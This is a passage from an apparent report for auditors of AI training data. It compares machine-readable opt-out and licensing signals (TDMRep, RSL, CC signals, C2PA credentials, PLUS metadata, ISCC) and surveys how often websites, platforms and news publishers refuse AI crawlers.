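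Academic publishers have adopted TDMRep widely. W3C's *TDMRep Adopters* lists Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis, Sage, IEEE and the American Chemical Society, most of them with a site file and a policy. *STM TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)* (Ripamonti, 2026) describes a more thorough approach at Elsevier, which puts the reservation in a site file, headers, HTML tags, distributed files and Crossref records. The Crossref records let an auditor find the reservation from a DOI alone. Book publishers prefer to mark the files themselves because, as Le Meur (2026) told the W3C group in March, crawlers don't usually collect e-books. The German distributor Bookwire adds the reservation to every EPUB it handles.

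Newspapers use TDMRep less. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, counts 6 TDMRep site files among 502 publishers on its page */.well-known/tdmrep.json*. Because it covers only site files, the count misses papers such as *Les Echos*, which W3C lists as using HTML tags.

There is much less evidence that developers read the signal. Ripamonti reports more enquiries from companies and researchers who had detected Elsevier's marks, but gives no figures. According to specification.website, no major crawler operator has publicly committed to honouring TDMRep. The guide names one service for model trainers that reads TDMRep, run by Spawning. However, Keller (2026) reports in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* that Spawning apparently ceased operations in summer 2025.

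As with robots.txt, an auditor needs the reservation that was in force when the developer made the copy. A September 2026 thread in W3C's *public-tdmrep* archive is titled "A daily, sealed record of TDMRep files across 128,000 EU domains". Such a record could supply dated evidence for site files, but not for headers, HTML tags or marks inside PDFs.

### Really Simple Licensing

TDMRep leaves the licence terms to a separate policy, whereas Really Simple Licensing (RSL) makes them the main part of the signal. The publisher lists in an XML file the uses it permits, what they cost and which legal terms apply. The standard also covers how software finds the file and how a developer obtains authorisation.

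The RSL Collective published the first version of its standard in July 2025 and version 1.0 that November. Keller, who also co-edits the IETF's vocabulary draft, traces how the list of uses changed over that period. The July version drew on the IETF's terms. A September revision replaced these with Cloudflare's `search`, `ai-input` and `ai-train` and added a catch-all. Version 1.0 has a wider list, which includes `ai-index`, for adding content to an AI system's internal index or retrieval database, and `ai-all`, for every AI use. An auditor therefore has to interpret a licence file according to the version it was written for.

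A publisher can also attach RSL's optional default terms, which declare that any restriction in the licence is an express reservation under Article 4. An RSL file with these terms can both list prices and serve as an EU opt-out.

RSL was still at version 1.0 in January 2026. Its supporters included Creative Commons, many US publishers, and Cloudflare and other large content delivery networks, which carry web traffic for publishers. The networks' support gives RSL a possible means of enforcement that TDMRep lacks, because a network can block a crawler that hasn't paid. Cloudflare was privately testing its own pay-per-crawl system at the time.

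Keller mainly objects that RSL treats control over a website as if it were copyright. A forum, for example, could offer a licence to posts that its users wrote. Keller also argues that payment terms favour companies with the staff and money to manage them, and that RSL's documentation barely covers uses that copyright law permits without a licence.

In an audit, a developer might produce a valid RSL licence from a site that had no right to grant it. A developer without a licence might not have needed one, if an exception such as Article 3 covered the copying. The licence file also doesn't show whether anyone paid, so the auditor would need invoices or the network's access records.

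### Creative Commons signals

Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the licences of that name, is working on a less commercial alternative for holders of datasets and other collections. Creative Commons' *CC Signals* (2025) describes the goal as letting them state how AI developers should use the material, in ways that uphold "reciprocity, recognition, and sustainability".

The CC signals design builds on the IETF's preferences. Le Meur (2026) circulated extracts from the design to the W3C group in May. A collection's holder first opts out of one or more categories of machine use, then adds a signal that makes an exception for developers who give something back. A museum might refuse generative AI training in general but allow it for those developers. A holder who only wants to refuse doesn't need a CC signal.

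The categories in those extracts are automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, AI use and search. Only generative AI training and search have counterparts in the IETF's August draft.

Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (April 2026) says the project is no longer limited to signalling preferences and will address why developers find those preferences so easy to ignore. According to its *cc signals* page, Creative Commons met open-knowledge organisations in Chicago on 2 and 3 November to refine its first legal tool. It plans an alpha version for early 2027. The signals are therefore unlikely to help audit models trained before then, and checking a later model against them would require evidence of what its developer gave back.

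Creative Commons licences are a separate matter. They have been in use for more than twenty years, and many Crossref records link to them. CC BY, the most permissive of the common ones, lets anyone copy and adapt a work, including commercially, if they credit the author.

### When the signals conflict

Suppose an auditor finds the text of a journal article in a training set and looks up the article's signals for the date of the crawl. The site's robots.txt allowed the path, the page's header had `tdm-reservation: 1`, and the Crossref record lists a CC BY licence.

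| Signal | What it implies | Its own rule for conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt: allow | The crawler may fetch the page | The longest matching path wins, within the file |
| TDMRep: 1 | Mining needs permission unless an exception applies | The more specific mark wins, within TDMRep |
| Licence: CC BY | Anyone may copy and adapt the article if they credit the author | None that covers the other two signals |

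A crawler can obey robots.txt and still collect a page whose owner has reserved mining rights, so those two signals are compatible. The reservation, however, conflicts with the licence.

STM's guidance suggests an innocent explanation. A publisher may set the header to 1 across its site because even an open-access article's page contains the publisher's own material. It can then put a 0 in the article's PDF to show that it reserves nothing in that copy, and under TDMRep this overrides the header. If the developer collected the PDF, there is no conflict. If it collected the web page, the article's text is probably still available under CC BY, while the reservation covers the rest of the page. The auditor therefore has to establish which file the developer collected and who owned each part of it.

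If the publisher had instead expressed its choices as IETF preferences, with a refusal in the page header and a permission attached to the PDF, and a developer took both to apply to the article, the refusal would take precedence. Under the IETF approach the more restrictive statement applies, whereas under TDMRep the more specific one does, so the two can lead to opposite results when a site's statement conflicts with a file's.

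Combining the protocols is also difficult. Le Meur (2026) suggests that a publisher could reserve all mining rights through TDMRep and then use IETF signals to permit particular uses. On that reading, `tdm-reservation: 1` beside a permission to train is a general rule with an exception. The guide on specification.website calls almost the same pairing, a reservation beside Cloudflare's `ai-train=yes`, a contradiction. Slides from the W3C group describe another case, where a preference in the header conflicts with the policy file the header links to. They suggest that the header could take precedence, but only as a possible change to TDMRep.

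There is no common order of precedence among these signals, partly because separate bodies wrote the rules and each set covers only its own signals. The signals also come from people with different powers. The site operator controls robots.txt, the publisher usually sets the reservation, and the author may own the copyright and have chosen the licence. If the operator's refusal always took precedence, a website could override an author who wanted the work to be free. Always following the open licence instead would be easy to exploit, because anyone can put a CC BY notice on a copied article.

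Keller thinks agreement on a single protocol is unrealistic and proposes a shared vocabulary instead, so that software can translate a preference from one system to another. This would help an auditor compare a training refusal in RSL with one in a robots.txt file. The auditor would still have to determine which one prevails, and whether the person who set it had the right to do so.

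## Content credentials and other marks inside files

A photographer or news agency can put its terms inside an image file, much as TDMRep lets publishers mark a PDF. The terms then stay with the picture when a crawler saves it without the web page around it. IPTC argued for this approach in a position paper to the internet's standards bodies. But a lot of ordinary software discards such marks, often before any crawler arrives.

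### How a content credential works

The most elaborate of these marks is the content credential. Its standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A credential is a block of data, usually stored in the file itself, with three layers:

1. Assertions are statements about the file, such as which camera took a picture, how someone edited it or whether AI generated it. One assertion holds a hash, a short string that software calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
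2. The claim gathers the assertions together and records a hash of each.
3. The signature seals the claim. The camera or program that made the credential signs with a private key, and a certificate lets anyone else check the signature.

Verification software works through the layers in reverse. It checks the signature, looks for the certificate on a list of trusted signers and recalculates the hashes. If someone has altered the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the assertion. If they then change the assertion to match the picture, it no longer matches the hash in the claim, and they can't sign a corrected claim without the signer's key.

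A valid credential should mean that a trusted tool signed its statements and that the protected part of the file hasn't changed since. The statements may still be false or incomplete. C2PA gives the example of someone who crops a picture in a program that ignores credentials. The next compatible program signs the cropped version with no record of the crop, and its signer implicitly vouches for the result. A composite picture can include the credentials of the pictures that went into it, but usually not the pictures themselves, so a verifier has to trust the check that the design program made at the time.

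Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues' *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) found that even the narrow conclusion can be wrong. The standard lets a tool leave some bytes out of the hash, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves out the location. The researchers changed the location in a signed photo, and a certified verifier displayed the false location without a warning. In another case, Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the certificate, but months later one verifier still showed the signature as valid, another showed it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

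Their findings about dates matter most for training data, because an auditor often needs to know whether a refusal came before the crawl. Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so the team could replace it without detection. IPTC (2026) maintains that recent versions of the standard have fixed earlier flaws, for instance by requiring secure timestamps. But requiring a timestamp doesn't stop someone from swapping it, and Golaszewski and colleagues report that the April 2026 version addressed none of their concerns. Credentials can also expire, so an auditor may be unable to verify one that was valid when the developer collected the file. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot programme passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

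### The training and data mining assertion

One optional assertion records whether others may use the file for AI. C2PA defined it, but by March 2024 had moved it to the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which now operates under the Decentralized Identity Foundation. The prefix on the labels changed from `c2pa.` to `cawg.`, so an auditor's software has to look for both, although Adobe's Leonard Rosenthol (2024) told a W3C mailing list that nothing had changed technically.

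The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024), a draft of version 1.1, defines four uses:

| Entry | Use it covers |
|---|---|
| `cawg.data_mining` | Extracting text or data to find patterns, including text visible in an image |
| `cawg.ai_inference` | Giving the file to a trained model as input |
| `cawg.ai_generative_training` | Training a model that could generate content |
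| `cawg.ai_training` | Training other models, such as those that classify images |

The last label is easy to misread. A photographer who refuses only `cawg.ai_training` has refused the training of classifiers but not of image generators.

Each entry takes the value `allowed`, `notAllowed` or `constrained`. A constrained use needs permission or has conditions, which the signer can describe in a text field. Without further information, software must treat it as not allowed. The draft's sample file permits data mining only "on days whose names end in 'y'". This covers every day of the week, but a crawler that can't interpret the condition would have to treat data mining as not allowed.

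A file can contain two signatures that cover its training assertion, one from a product and one from a person or organization. Under C2PA's current rules, only hardware and software products sign credentials. An editing program's signature on a training refusal shows that the refusal was in the file when the program signed it, but not who wanted it there. A photographer or publisher can endorse the refusal by adding an identity assertion, which they sign with their own certificate and which lists the assertions they endorse. The auditor should check that the list includes the training assertion.

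Few people are likely to do this yet. IPTC says a publisher's certificate costs from hundreds to the low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and in July 2026 it knew of only one commercial tool with built-in support for its recommended method.

To protect sources, IPTC also recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher removes all existing credentials from a picture and adds a new one containing only the information it is willing to vouch for. If a freelance photographer had refused AI training in the original credential, the refusal would be lost unless the publisher repeated it.

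### Photo metadata and content codes

Photographers can more simply state their terms in the metadata that holds captions and credits. In 2023, IPTC added a Data Mining field to its photo metadata standard, using values defined by the PLUS Coalition, which sets standards for image licensing. Camera Bits' *Now in Photo Mechanic* lists eight values, including "Allowed", "Prohibited", separate prohibitions on AI training and generative AI training, and several that refer to more detailed terms elsewhere. There is also "Unspecified", but CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, warns that the absence of a prohibition is not permission.

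The field has no signature of its own, so anyone with a free metadata editor can change it. Translating it into the CAWG assertion is also risky. A draft by IPTC (2023) paired the PLUS restriction on AI training with the assertion's `ai_training` entry. On a plain reading, the PLUS value covers all AI training, but the CAWG entry does not cover generative models. Software that followed this pairing literally would lose the refusal of generative AI training, which is probably the part photographers care about most.

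Software computes the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an ISO standard since 2024, from a file's content. The file doesn't have to store the code, because anyone with a copy can compute it again. One part of the code is an ordinary hash, which changes completely if someone re-saves the file. Another part is similar for similar images or texts. With a 64-bit code, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 bits on average, so a difference of two or three bits suggests two versions of the same picture.

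TDM·AI, a protocol for AI opt-outs, attaches a signed declaration of training preferences to an ISCC. An auditor could compute codes for a whole dataset and look for matching declarations, even if the developer had removed all the metadata. Because ISCC also covers writing, this could work on articles reduced to plain text. The method depends on the rightholder having registered the work, and it identifies the work rather than the copy, so a licensed reprint and a pirated one would have almost the same code.

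| Mark | Where the preference is | Signature | After someone shrinks and re-saves the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAWG assertion | In the file's content credential | Yes | Missing, or no longer matches the image |
| PLUS Data Mining | In ordinary photo metadata | None of its own | Present only if the program copied the metadata |
| TDM·AI with ISCC | In a declaration outside the file | Yes | Approximate match still possible |

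### What survives publication and upload

Many marks disappear before the public sees the file. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly crawl of news sites, examined 7,350 images from 477 publishers on 1 November. Only 9.9% had any IPTC metadata, and 0.54%, or about 40 images, had a content credential. The crawl found no IPTC metadata on 377 of the sites, while all 20 images sampled from the German daily *taz* had some. The figures don't distinguish images that never had marks from those that lost them before reaching readers, but IPTC's *About Metawatch* attributes missing metadata to both publishers and the delivery networks that automatically process their images.

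Statements about AI training are rarer still. IPTC found the PLUS field in images from 14 of 547 publishers. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* page lists IPTC itself as the only one of 502 publishers that uses the assertion.

Credentials that survive don't always pass verification. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) describes an earlier crawl, in July, that found 15 credentials among 6,845 images. Thirteen were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one was on an image whose bytes had changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery network recompresses the file. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, more than anyone else. For now, credentials on news sites may therefore be more useful for spotting AI-generated images in a dataset than for finding restricted photographs.

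Social media platforms remove most of the marks that remain. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters confirmed that a video made with OpenAI's Sora had a content credential, then uploaded it to eight platforms. All eight stripped the credential.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results from a broader test a year later. The researchers made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files had machine-readable signals of AI origin. Most of these signals were missing from the posts the researchers could download, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own detection tools could still find. Only TikTok consistently added credentials for its own AI labels, and YouTube did so for some posts, but these labels do not replace a creator's training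 preference.

Some platforms read the credential before discarding it. LinkedIn displays a credential icon over signed images and lets users see who signed them, but according to IPTC the image it serves no longer contains the credential, so a crawler that saves the image does not get the credential with it.

A screenshot loses the original file's credentials because it is a new file made from the pixels on a screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists re-encoding as another way credentials are lost, though it gives no test results. A program that resizes or converts an image may copy the old credential into the new file, but the credential's hash will no longer match the image. The signature may still show that somebody once signed a refusal, but not that the refusal belonged to this picture, because someone could have copied it from another file.

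### Recovering a lost credential

C2PA's remedy is to keep a second copy of the credential in an online database and link it to the picture without relying on metadata. The signer can embed an identifier in the pixels as an invisible watermark, or compute a fingerprint, a code that stays roughly the same when the picture changes a little. Anyone who later finds a copy without its metadata can read the watermark or recompute the fingerprint and look up the credential. If the picture has changed since signing, the original hash won't match it, so the link depends on how reliable the watermark or fingerprint is.

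IPTC expects these links to survive cropping, rotation and screenshots in favourable cases. The upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues gives this some support, since Google's SynthID watermark was among the signals the platforms left in place. However, SynthID marks AI-generated content, and the test didn't try to recover training preferences.

IPTC warns that all current algorithms miss real matches and report false ones, but gives no rates. Even a low rate of false matches could matter in a large dataset. Suppose a dataset has 100 million images, of which 0.5% contain a watermark linked to a training refusal. If the detector finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it returns 450,000 correct matches and 99,500 false ones, so about 18% of its matches are wrong. If only 0.05% of the images are marked, the share of wrong matches rises to 69%. IPTC recommends storing a thumbnail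 of the original with each record, so that someone can compare the two pictures before accusing a developer.

Looking up the records is awkward too. Most watermarking systems are proprietary, because a published algorithm is easier to defeat, and C2PA requires verifiers to query every registered system. Adobe has published its TrustMark system, so IPTC considers it protection only against accidental loss. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), moving a watermark from one piece of media to another is difficult but possible, especially with machine learning. A forger could therefore attach a genuine refusal or permission to the wrong picture.

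### Using these marks in an audit

An auditor needs the files as the crawler saved them, because image pipelines usually decode each file into pixels and resize it before training, which discards the metadata. The auditor can then list every image that contains a refusal and ask the developer to show a licence or cite a legal exception. Hutiri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and others that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large training dataset of images and captions.

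However, if restricted news photographs have credentials at the rate IPTC measured in November, a search for credentials would find only about one in 185 of them, and only some of those would include a training assertion. These marks are even rarer in older collections, because the first consumer camera to sign its pictures, a Leica, came out in October 2023, and the PLUS field dates from the same year.

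C2PA's standard now covers plain text, PDFs and e-books, but a training pipeline that keeps only the words of a PDF loses the file's credential. Credentials are therefore a poor defence against leakage of text benchmarks, for which watermarks in the wording itself are one better option. Credentials are also poor at identifying hazardous material, because they record where a file came from, not whether it is dangerous. Lists of hashes are more useful for identifying known illegal images.

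Removing a credential takes no skill, and C2PA acknowledges that its design offers no protection against complete removal. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that deterring removal would require verifiers to treat missing metadata as suspicious. That can't work for training data while more than 99% of news images have no credential. A developer who deliberately deleted refusals would have files that look like everyone else's. The best evidence of deletion would be an original copy from the crawl, or a log of which files had credentials when they arrived.

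Someone can also sign a false claim. A person who copies an unsigned photograph can open it in a certified program, set generative training to `allowed` and export a file with a valid credential. The credential accurately records what the user entered, and the pixels haven't changed since. A dataset seller could do this to thousands of photographs and offer them to developers as cleared for training. Someone could also sign a refusal to allow training on a public-domain picture.

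An identity assertion makes this riskier for the cheat because it names the person or organization making the claim. But a signature that identifies the signer doesn't prove that they own the work. A newspaper might sign a freelancer's photograph in good faith and permit AI training, even though its contract covered only publication. An auditor who finds a signed permission in a dataset therefore has to ask for the contract between the photographer and the signer.

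## How many sites carry a signal, and who sets it

Published estimates of the share of websites that refuse AI training run from under 1% to 81%, mainly because researchers looked at different sites and counted different things. An auditor has to pick the figure that fits the material being audited, since coverage limits how much a signal-based check can find. Many site owners never set their signals themselves, so the auditor also needs to know who did.

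### Opt-outs on five national webs

Most surveys cover popular sites or news publishers. Lawenda instead took every domain under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German country codes that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September 2026, added some older finds to the Polish list, and visited them all in October. Of these sites, 3,445,751 responded. A site counted as opting out if it had at least one of these:

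- a TDMRep reservation
- a robots.txt group that names a generative AI crawler and disallows the whole site
- Cloudflare's `ai-train=no` line
- a `noai` tag
- a plain-language refusal in robots.txt comments, in ai.txt or in llms.txt, a file that describes a site to language models

Files that block all crawlers without naming an AI crawler didn't count. Including them would have raised the national rates only slightly, to between 1.19% and 4.03%.

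By this definition, 45,837 sites (1.3%) opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic, with Poland at 2.08% and Slovakia at 2.94%. In every country, more than 93% of opt-outs mainly used robots.txt lines, either crawler rules or Cloudflare's signals, and at most 1.73% mainly used TDMRep. Lawenda also searched terms-of-service pages in separate samples and estimated that at most 0.092% of sites refuse mining or AI training there. An auditor who reads only robots.txt will therefore miss few published refusals in these countries.

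Many of the refusals are narrow, however. Among sites that opted out through crawler rules, between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) named only one company's crawlers. The share that also blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. The rest left Common Crawl free to copy pages they had refused to companies such as OpenAI.

Lawenda tested the classification on 300 sites, which a language model labelled from a written guide without access to the software's answers. The model and the software agreed on whether there was an opt-out for 299 of the sites. The software had marked 121 sites as opting out, and the model labelled 120 of those the same way.

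Missed opt-outs are harder to rule out because opt-outs are so rare. Lawenda scanned 20,000 apparently silent sites in each country for words that an opt-out would need, and found such words on 7.49% of them. The model labelled 100 of these and found one missed opt-out. The true rate could be as high as 5.45%, which would amount to 0.41% of all sites, compared with the 1.33% where the software detected an opt-out. In that worst case, the survey would have caught only 76% of opt-outs. The check also couldn't find rules against AI crawlers missing from the software's list.

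### Defaults set by platforms

Lawenda then tried to work out who had written each robots.txt file by comparing it with the templates that shop platforms and hosting companies use for their customers. Vendor defaults, which are opt-outs that are present unless the site owner removes them, accounted for 78% of opt-outs on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list, and 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

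Nearly all of the Czech and Slovak defaults come from one company, the e-commerce platform Shoptet. Lawenda looked up archived robots.txt files for 25 of its shops and found that 23 had gained the line `search=yes, ai-train=no` between August and September 2026. A trial shop in November came with the refusal already selected. About 60% of Czech Shoptet shops now carry the line. If Shoptet shops didn't carry it, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%.

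Site owners rarely change a platform's default setting for AI crawlers. On IdoSell, a Polish platform that blocks AI crawlers by default, 95.2% of shops have the block. Where owners have to turn the opt-out on themselves, few do. At most 2.09% of sites behind Cloudflare use its managed robots.txt, and 0.19% of sites built with Squarespace use its AI opt-out.

In Lawenda's statistical model, platforms account for 90% of the difference between the Czech and German opt-out rates, so the difference doesn't show that Czechs mind AI training more or have a better law. The model can't prove cause and effect, partly because it identifies a site's platform from the same file that contains the opt-out. But an identical line suddenly appeared on Shoptet's shops, which is hard to explain unless the platform added it.

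Suppose an auditor finds two pages from Shoptet shops in a training set, one crawled in July 2026 and the other in late September. The September page probably came with a refusal and the July page without one, even if neither owner had thought about AI. The server still declared the refusal, so a developer who promised to honour such lines should have dropped the September page. Whether the refusal counts as the rightholder's decision is legally unsettled. An auditor can still, as Lawenda did, compare each file with the known templates and report the defaults separately. The remaining files aren't all written by owners either, since 43% of the apparently individual ones were labelled as generated by software.

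A vendor's list can also be wrong. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reproduces the ten names that Squarespace added to robots.txt when a customer refused AI crawlers. They included `anthropic-ai` and `Claude-Web` but not ClaudeBot, the crawler Anthropic documents. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, found the same mistake on 4.5% of websites, and Anthropic told them that the other two names weren't its own. Squarespace customers who used the setting presumably believed they had refused Anthropic.

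### Sites missing from the count

All five of Lawenda's national lists come from Common Crawl, whose crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt. A site that blocks CCBot therefore tends to be missing from the list, and its opt-out isn't counted. To find out how much this matters, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry's public list of all 493,505 registered names. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30% opted out (95% confidence interval 3.87% to 4.78%).

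| Slovak registry sample | On Common Crawl's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable sites | 2,010 | 5,777 |
| Any opt-out | 2.94% | 4.78% |
| Opt-out that blocks CCBot | 0.35% | 2.75% |
| Opt-out that doesn't name CCBot | 2.59% | 2.03% |

The last row shows no clear difference, so the gap comes from the sites that block CCBot. A survey based on the list would report 2.94% instead of the true figure of about 4.30%, missing about a third of the opt-outs. It would also misrepresent who sets them. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sites that used it were absent from the list. Vendor defaults made up only 30% of opt-outs in the random sample, compared with 71% on the list.

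The rate an auditor should use depends on where the developer got its pages. The lower rate is more accurate for a dataset built from the same summer's Common Crawl snapshots, because most of the sites that block CCBot were never in the archive. If the developer used its own crawler, 4.30% is more accurate. Nobody knows the equivalent correction for the other four countries, whose registries don't publish their lists.

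Older snapshots also contain pages from sites that later refused crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, sampled FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text drawn from Common Crawl. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, blocked Common Crawl from those pages.

Sites that refuse a researcher's request for robots.txt cause a similar problem. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites. It originally gave a GPTBot blocking rate of 25.2%, based on the 7,083 sites whose rules seemed clear. It counted 715 of these as blocking GPTBot because their servers had refused to provide robots.txt. Under RFC 9309 a crawler may treat such a site as unrestricted, so four days later AnswerIndex removed the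 715 from the count. That recount alone lowered the rate to 16.8%. The new figure follows the standard, but it leaves out sites that may be refusing all robots at the firewall, which is a firmer refusal than a robots.txt rule.

The share of sites carrying a signal can fall even as their number rises, if the survey's sample grows. *A Further Look Into the Prevalence of Various ML Opt–Out Protocols* (Xue, 2024) found that the share of robots.txt files naming GPTBot fell from 1.8% to 1.3% between two Common Crawl samples in late 2023. The number of files naming it rose by about 32,000, but the second sample had about 50% more files overall.

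### Why the rates differ so much

Several other studies put Lawenda's figures in context. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read the robots.txt files of the million sites most visited in Google's Chrome browser. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, drew a random sample of 600 business-software and finance companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator, and could determine the rules for 569. They have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell measurements of companies' visibility in AI answers, but they fixed their counting rules in advance. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* tracks about 500 news publishers. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* reports a count by BuzzStream, a marketing-software company, of the top 100 news sites in the US and the UK. Longpre and colleagues checked the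 domains behind three training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, as they stood in April 2024.

| Sites | What counted as a refusal | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| German sites on Common Crawl's list (Lawenda) | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% |
| Startups (Mehri and colleagues) | Block on at least one AI training crawler | 3.2% |
| Random domains in the training datasets (Longpre and colleagues) | Full block on at least one AI or archive crawler | 3.4% |
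| Random Slovak domains (Lawenda) | Any opt-out from AI training | 4.30% |
| Top million (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | Full block on GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Top 10,000, readable robots.txt files only (AnswerIndex) | Block on GPTBot | 16.8% |
| Top thousand (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | Full block on GPTBot | 25.2% |
| 2,000 largest domains in each training dataset (Longpre and colleagues) | Full block on at least one AI or archive crawler | 26.5% |
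| News publishers (IPTC) | Block on GPTBot | 38.1% |
| Top 100 UK news sites (Press Gazette) | Block on AI training crawlers | 77% |
| Top 100 US news sites (Press Gazette) | Block on AI training crawlers | 81% |

Popularity explains much of this. In Lawenda's data, sites on a standard popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones, and 31.3% of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000 opted out. Bigger sites are more likely to employ someone who maintains robots.txt, and their text may be worth more to developers. Lawenda warns that the data don't measure either factor, and that owners of small sites may not opt out because they want AI search to find them.

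Blocking rates also vary by sector. In the top million sites, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found GPTBot blocked on 4.0% of shopping sites, 9.0% of education sites and more than 14% of news and politics sites. IPTC found that 50.9% of news publishers blocked none of the 63 AI-related crawlers it tracks, while 24.2%, about half of those that blocked any, blocked more than twenty.

A search that checks only article pages or only site files misses many of the news publishers that use TDMRep. IPTC's *TDMRep* page lists nine publishers, out of 547, that put the reservation in their article pages. IPTC also found six with a site file, and only the *Chicago Tribune* is in both groups.

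Some of the remaining spread comes from how a refusal is defined. HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025) reports that 4.5% of desktop sites name GPTBot in robots.txt, up from 2.9% a year earlier. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports almost 21% among the top thousand sites. But a file can also name a crawler to allow it. Among the startups, 98 files named GPTBot and only 11 sites blocked it, so an auditor who counted every mention as a refusal would overstate the number of blocks almost ninefold.

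Counts of named crawlers miss refusals too. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that Dow Jones, the Journal's owner, switched in May to blocking every crawler not on an approved list. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers, including Reuters, now do the same. Lawenda's rules would not count this kind of wildcard block as an opt-out, because it doesn't name an AI use.

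Estimates of how common restrictive terms of service are depend heavily on definitions. Longpre and colleagues estimated, with wide margins of error, that about half of the tokens in the three datasets came from sites whose terms restrict crawling or AI. Lawenda's estimate was below 0.1% of sites, but it counted only refusals of text mining or AI training, whereas Longpre and colleagues included general bans on crawling. Their figure is also a share of text rather than of sites.

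Robots.txt rates also depend on whether one counts sites or text. Suppose ten large sites hold 40% of the web's text and 1,000 small ones hold the rest. If half of the large sites and 1% of the small ones refuse training, only 15 of the 1,010 sites (1.5%) refuse. But if the refusing sites hold an average amount of text for their group, they account for 0.5 × 40% + 0.01 × 60% = 20.6% of the text. The gap is smaller in real datasets. In April 2024, Longpre and colleagues found full blocks on 3.4% of randomly chosen domains, and estimated that blocked domains supplied 5% to 7% of the tokens. A year earlier, their share of tokens had been about 1%.

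For restricted data, the share of text is usually more useful than the share of sites, because it is closer to the share of works covered. Neither figure helps much with benchmark leakage, where the only signal that matters may be the robots.txt file of the one site that hosts the questions.

### Reputable and misinformation sites

Among news sites, reputable ones disallow AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses the accuracy of news sources. Of the sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones fully disallowed at least one AI crawler. If sites without a file are included, the rates are 58% and 7%. The rate among reputable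 sites rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% within four months.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found much the same for GPTBot alone. In their study, 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Both studies rely on the same organisation's ratings, so any bias in those ratings would affect both.

Popularity probably explains part of the gap. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues examined the misinformation sites in the world's top 10,000 and found that four of the 14 they could reach (29%) blocked an AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites in general. Fourteen sites are too few to show how much popularity matters. The researchers argue that it can't explain the whole gap, but their comparison looks at the popularity of sites that already block a crawler, which doesn't settle the question.

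The researchers also tested how servers respond to AI crawlers. They requested each home page under the name ClaudeBot, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused to serve it, so the gap between the two groups in robots.txt did not appear in server behavior. They repeated the test with `anthropic-ai`. Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both names, only one had rules against both in its robots.txt. A robots.txt file that contains no refusal is therefore poor evidence that a site is open to AI crawlers, especially for misinformation sites.

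Commercial interest seems to explain the declared refusals better than the content does. A Dow Jones executive told Deck that under the new policy outsiders "must negotiate and partner directly with us". The *Journal*'s approved list includes three OpenAI crawlers, and OpenAI has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with the paper's parent company. OpenAI can therefore crawl articles that are closed to other developers. Sites that depend on attention or exist to spread propaganda have little reason to keep any developer out.

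Honouring opt-outs can raise the share of misinformation in training data. At the rates that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured, removing every site that refuses at least one AI crawler from a set of 1,000 reputable sites and 1,000 misinformation sites would leave 400 reputable sites and 909 misinformation sites. The misinformation share would rise from 50% to 69%.

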